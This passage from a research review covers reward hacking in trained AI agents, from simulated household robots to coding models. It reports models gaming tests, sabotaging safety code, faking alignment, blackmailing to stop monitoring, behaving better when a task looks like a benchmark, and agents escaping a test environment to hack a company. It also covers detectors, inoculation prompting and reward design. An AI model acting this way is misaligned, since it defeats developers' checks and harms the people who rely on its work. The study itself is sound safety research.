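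Suppose an exploit starts at 1% of rollouts and earns 1 more reward than everything else. With $\beta = 1$ it rises only to about 2.7%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it rises to 99.6%. A correct solution with the same starting frequency and reward advantage would rise by the same amount. The penalty limits good and bad changes alike, so one strong enough to prevent an unlikely exploit also prevents the agent from learning an equally unlikely solution.

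Stopping training early has the same limitation. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes a method for finding the point where true performance starts to fall, but this requires some measure of true performance.

Developers can also retrain a learned judge on the agent's recent attempts, as Choudhury did with process reward models. If no state check can label those attempts, people have to label them. In the earlier example of a robot that learns to hold an object over its target, about 79% of the judge's passes were false after two rounds of training, so a sample of 200 passes would contain roughly 158 useful corrections. The agent may then find a new weakness in the retrained judge, and developers would have to repeat the work.

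### Penalties from inside the model

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tried to detect exploitation from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. In their experiments on coding problems, they deliberately let small models rewrite the tests that determined their reward, but did not suggest doing so.

The models tried to cheat almost immediately, but their own code failed the tests they wrote. They went back to solving problems honestly for a while, rarely succeeded, and after about 25 steps learned to replace the tests with harmless print statements. When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but Llama-3.2-3B still went back to cheating. Giving an agent tasks it can solve is therefore a partial remedy.

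To build their detector, Wu and Tang wrote pairs of sentences about everyday situations in which one sentence describes taking an illegitimate shortcut and the other doesn't. The average difference between the activations gives a direction, and an answer's score is how far its activations point that way. If an answer's score is above its group's average, training changes its reward $r$ to

$$r' = r\,\bigl(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\bigr)$$

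where $z$ is how many standard deviations the score is above average. With $\alpha = 1$ and $z = 1$, a successful cheat's reward falls from 3.5 to 0.94, so it still pays. With $\alpha = 2$ it becomes −1.62. That probably explains why raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 2 reduced Phi-4-mini's cheating from 84.0% to 24.9%.

The table compares this method with others. "Cheats" is the share of test problems on which the model cheated when it could edit the tests, and "solves" is the share it solved when it couldn't edit them.

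| Training | Phi-4-mini cheats | Phi-4-mini solves | Llama cheats | Llama solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Removing the direction while the model writes | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Reward reduced by activation score | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No access to the tests during training | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

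All of these runs included a penalty for drifting from the starting model, with a coefficient of 0.001, but it didn't prevent the collapse in the first row. The activation method did better than the judge. Removing access to the tests (last row) worked far better than any penalty, which is the most useful result for a designer. Wu and Tang agree that restricting permissions is generally simpler.

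The activation method makes more sense for exploits that a designer can't simply block. Even then, a model trained against the score might learn to cheat without raising it. Wu and Tang found that the direction was almost the same in models trained with and without access to the tests, but they don't report the same comparison for models trained against the score. Inoculation prompting instead tries to limit what a model learns from cheating, by telling it during training that an exploit is allowed.

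### A combined design for heating the chicken wing

The following design combines several of these remedies for an agent that works in turns. Its weights are illustrative, and nobody has tested them. The reward for a rollout is

$$r = 10\,S + 0.2\,(g_1 + g_2 + g_3) - 0.02\,\min(n, 10) + 0.2\,S\,\bar{q}$$

$S$ is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 otherwise. The task succeeds only if the wing is hot and inside the microwave at the end, it warmed up while the microwave was running with its door closed, and no glass fell at any point. Checking these conditions requires a simulator that computes the arm's movements, which rules out EmboMatrix's shortcut.

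The three subgoals are picking up the wing at least once, having it in the microwave at the end, and having it hot at the end. The agent can earn each only once. $n$ is the number of invalid actions, and the total penalty for them is capped so that the agent can still experiment. $\bar{q}$ is the average accuracy of the agent's scene descriptions, measured as an F1 score by a fixed program. Averaging keeps longer episodes from earning more, and the score is gated so that describing the room earns nothing unless the wing gets heated. The subgoals are not gated, so the agent can still learn from failed rollouts.

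The added rewards total between −0.2 and 0.8, a range of 1, so the agent cannot gain by giving up more than ten percentage points of its success rate to collect them. Once the agent succeeds on half of a set of held-out tasks, the designer fades out the subgoal rewards, which lowers this limit to four points.

Training subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the weights still determine the size of the advantages. The table shows the advantages for a group of only the four failures, and for the same group with the success added.

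| Rollout | Reward | Advantage, failures only | Advantage, with the success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never finds the wing, four invalid actions | −0.08 | −0.36 | −2.46 |
| Picks up the wing, then describes the room until time runs out | 0.20 | −0.08 | −2.18 |
| Puts the wing inside but doesn't heat it | 0.40 | +0.12 | −1.98 |
| Heats the wing but knocks over a glass | 0.60 | +0.32 | −1.78 |
| Completes the task with 90% accurate descriptions | 10.78 | – | +8.40 |

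The advantages in the third column are small, so the agent will learn slowly at first and should start from demonstrations. Before training, one model tries to pass the success check without heating the wing properly, and another fixes the faults this exposes in the check. After each fix, a set of correct rollouts must still pass. During training, people regularly watch a random sample of the rollouts that passed. The final test uses new rooms and a different judge, neither of which influenced the schedule or the weights.

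Several exploits remain possible. When no attempt in a group succeeds, an attempt that heats the wing but knocks over a glass earns more than one that leaves the wing cold, so early training may encourage careless movements. An agent can also earn 0.4 each time by putting the wing inside and stopping. If failed attempts at the whole task earn nothing, stopping early earns more on average until those attempts succeed about 4% of the time. An agent that learns to stop early may never practise the whole task enough to reach that rate.

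The success check also misses anything its author didn't think of. The robot could drop the wing on the floor before heating it, or leave it in the microwave until it burns, and still pass. Errors in the physics simulation could still let the robot carry the wing without gripping it. Random audits will probably miss an exploit that appears in only a few rollouts.

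## Whether exploitation carries over to other tasks

If a robot stops just above a bell because its checker counts that as ringing it, some of its recorded successes are really failures. Some researchers think exploits can do much more harm than this. They argue that training makes exploits more common whenever they earn reward, that the agent learns a general tendency to exploit and not just one trick, and that this tendency remains after later training and appears when people use the agent.

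Wang, Tian and colleagues give a reason to expect exploitation to carry over to other tasks. An agent rewarded for shortcuts may learn to treat the evaluator as separate from the task and to look for whatever satisfies it. This would help the agent earn reward wherever an evaluator has faults. If the agent has instead learned only one trick, a designer can solve the problem by repairing one reward.

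### Exploits that pay

There is strong evidence that training reinforces exploits that increase reward. For example, the robot arm's reward from a learned judge rose even though the arm never fitted the nut on the peg. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adds evidence from small text-based grid worlds. Each world has an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden score for what the designer wanted. In a tomato-watering world, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the observed reward and 3.41 on the hidden score without any training in that world. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on the observed reward, the gap between the two measures widened. Finer credit assignment and prompts that encouraged exploration didn't fix this.

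Some examples of exploitation look more like ordinary failures. In a grid version of the boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two cells and earned an observed reward of 9.43, but a model that completed laps earned 24.07. The prompts also left out the goal, and telling one model to complete laps raised its hidden score from about −9 to 22.

Exploits can also enter before reinforcement learning begins. In Khalifa and Khan's *Countdown-Code* (2026), models learned reward hacking when as little as 1% of the fine-tuning examples contained it. The hacking resurfaced during reinforcement learning, which also spread it to other kinds of tasks. Designers of household agents often start from demonstrations, so they have reason to check the demonstrations for exploits too.

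### From coding shortcuts to sabotage

The main evidence for a general tendency comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). The researchers taught a pretrained model ways to cheat on coding tests, through synthetic documents or hints in the prompt, then trained it by reinforcement learning on exploitable coding environments from Anthropic's production training. One cheat makes the testing software record a pass by ending the program before any test runs.

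The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways the reward hadn't encouraged. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When given code for a safety project to work on, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. The researchers had taught it the cheats and chosen environments where the cheats worked, so this figure doesn't show how often ordinary training would have the same result.

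In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and described the available cheats in the prompt. They measured misbehaviour in simulated conversations and in two scenarios, one where the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system and one where it could frame a colleague. Misbehaviour rose as the model began to hack, but did not rise in runs where the model never learned to hack.

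In other experiments, training a model on one kind of exploit could lead it to another. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game code tests raised its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. A post titled *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that fine-tuning on fairly harmless hacks carried over to hacks that required causing serious harm and evading oversight.

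Models differ in how readily they carry exploitation over to other tasks. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, on which reinforcement learning produced less hacking than the researchers had expected. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry hacking from one coding problem to another. In their supervised fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily. Training on exploits may therefore produce a general tendency to hack, but not necessarily.

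### Inoculation prompting

MacDiarmid and colleagues also found a way to reduce the wider misbehaviour without stopping the cheating. During training, they told the model that the exploit was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its final misalignment was 75 to 90% lower.

A likely explanation is that the model already associates reward hacking with bad behaviour in general. Learning to cheat when it shouldn't would then strengthen other bad behaviour too, but using an exploit that the prompt permits would not, because it is no longer a sign of bad character. Jose and Stastny's results fit this explanation, since their inoculated models scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to hack. They also cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit from inoculation,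 so the method may not work for every model.

Jose and Stastny then tried to inoculate a model before it learned to hack, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model came to speak favourably of reward hacking, but after learning to hack it was more misaligned than models that hadn't seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

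Inoculation can also leave a model able to produce the unwanted behaviour. Two 2025 papers, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, introduced the method. The one on eliciting traits found that inoculated models rarely misbehaved by default, but that a prompt such as "You are evil" easily brought the behaviour back. Even "You write insecure code" did so to some degree. The one on instructing models to misbehave found that the prompts that elicit the unwanted behaviour most strongly before training also suppress it best afterwards, so developers can compare candidate prompts without a training run for each.

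A designer could inoculate a household agent by telling it during training that touching the microwave is all that counts. This might keep the exploit from affecting its behaviour on other tasks, but the agent would still learn to touch the microwave without heating the chicken wing.

### Habits and reward-seeking

A model can repeat an exploit out of habit, without considering what the grader rewards. For example, it might have learned to add a line that skips any difficult test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguishes such habits from reward-seeking, in which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

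To measure reward-seeking, they fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents state that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while the developer prefers ordinary loops. For the other copy, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

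Here $f$ is the use of list comprehensions, $\neg f$ is the use of ordinary loops, $G$ is what the grader prefers, and $D$ is what the developer prefers. If the first copy uses list comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 60 percentage points. A model that always writes loops the same way has a gap of 0.

The grader gap was 86 points for a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed far less for a Kimi K2.5 model that had learned to hack less thoroughly. Højmark and colleagues also tested checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run without safety training, and the gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. Training can therefore make a model more responsive to graders in general, but learning to exploit one reward doesn't necessarily have this effect.

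### Carry-over without training

Agents can also carry an exploit to a new task without any change to their weights. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Some agents saw a shared record in which a teammate's cheat was labelled "accepted", while others saw an empty record. Both groups then got a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen the accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of the others.

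The effect came from what was in the conversation and mostly disappeared when the conversation ended. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from one planted cheater on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. Results also depended on the model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

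Vaid's results are therefore weak evidence for a lasting tendency, but they matter for agents that keep a record of earlier attempts. If a robot agent's history includes an exploit that earned reward, the agent may try something similar on the next task. Fine-tuning a model on such histories could also make this temporary effect permanent.

### Later training and ordinary use

Safety training on ordinary chat prompts removed only part of the misbehaviour in MacDiarmid and colleagues' model. The model then behaved well in tests that resembled chats but remained misaligned when acting as an agent. More varied safety training worked better. This supports the claim that a tendency can survive later training, particularly if that training leaves out the situations where the tendency appears.

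Some recent models rarely cheat, which is the strongest evidence that the tendency is not inevitable. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines its figures with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
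|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan uses a broad definition of cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that had to free up storage deleted a file another team was still using. The low scores show that modern training doesn't have to produce frequent cheating, but what prevented it is unclear from the scores alone. The developers may have repaired their training environments or trained the models not to cheat, and some models may behave better when a task looks like a test.

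There is some evidence of that last possibility. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from one obviously artificial task, but it means a low score on a recognisable test may understate cheating elsewhere. On peralice's own unfinished benchmark, Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2, although Gray Swan gives the two models the same score.

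Rates also depend heavily on the task. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that 37.1% of passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for published solutions. The strictest instructions against cheating reduced the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 earlier models on tool-use tasks and found rates between 0% and 13.9%.

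It is harder to find out how often models cheat outside tests. One argument is that models may cheat mostly in settings that look like evaluations, since a model that tries to please a grader has less to exploit when there is none. But that wouldn't make the model safe in ordinary use. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* points out that a model that behaves well only to please a grader might stop when there isn't one.

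Agents that cheat on a test can also do damage outside it. InternetUA reports that in July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects public complaints about AI agents. A language model labelled 217 of the 3,607 reports as reward hacking. Nobody has verified these reports, and they can't show how often reward hacking happens because the total number of uses is unknown. But they suggest that users encounter it in ordinary work.

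### Agents trained in simulated homes

Nobody appears to have fully tested whether exploitation carries over to other tasks in agents trained in simulated homes or with simulated robot arms. A direct test would be to train an agent until it exploits a household reward, then check whether it cheats more on unrelated tasks than an agent trained with a repaired reward. The nearest evidence comes from Çağatan and Zhao's grid worlds, where the gap between observed reward and hidden score grew on the training task, but that doesn't show that exploitation carries over to other tasks.

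Many shortcuts in household tasks may be just fixed routines. The script that solves ALFWorld by visiting likely places in order has no disposition to cheat and would be useless on a coding problem. A language-model agent that learned the same routine might search an unfamiliar kitchen badly, but that would be no reason to expect it to tamper with tests in coding tasks.

Household exploits may also carry over to other tasks less than coding exploits do. In the main coding experiments, the models had learned about the cheats beforehand, and language models have read plenty of text about cheating on tests. An agent that earns a reward for touching the microwave may have no instruction against it and nothing to suggest that it is cheating. If exploits carry over because the model associates them with bad behaviour, an exploit that the agent doesn't recognise as cheating should carry over less.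 This is a guess, and it would be less reassuring for a stronger agent that could work out how its checker differs from its instructions.

A developer could test whether an agent has learned a routine or something more general by training two copies of it, one with a checker that accepts stopping above a bell and the other with a repaired checker. If the first copy exploits only other bell tasks, by stopping above the bell, it has learned a routine. If it also exploits a faulty microwave or a faulty programming test more often than the second copy does, it has probably learned something more general. Both copies should be able to do the microwave and programming tasks honestly, because otherwise a copy might leave a fault unexploited only because it lacks the skill.

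An exploit learned in simulation can reappear on a real robot even if the agent has no general tendency to cheat. Whether it does depends on what made the exploit work in simulation. If an agent learned to carry plates without gripping them because simulated objects stuck to its open gripper, it would drop them in a real kitchen. But an agent that learned to stop above the bell could do the same with a real arm, even without a reward, because its policy is already fixed.

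Exploits of learned judges may be harder to notice. If a robot has learned to hold an object over its target because a vision-language model scores the image as a success, the same model may also give a high score to video of the real robot, so the developer would see high scores both in simulation and on the real robot. Repairing the checker before training, as Zeng and colleagues did for software tasks, would remove the incentive for that exploit, whether or not learning it makes the agent more likely to exploit other tasks.

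Exploitation could also carry over from coding to robotics. The models in Artificial Analysis' humanoid tests controlled the robot by writing programs, so a habit of writing code to satisfy a faulty test could affect how they complete a physical task. If a developer trained a smaller robot agent on the models' successful attempts, the training data would include any exploits among them.
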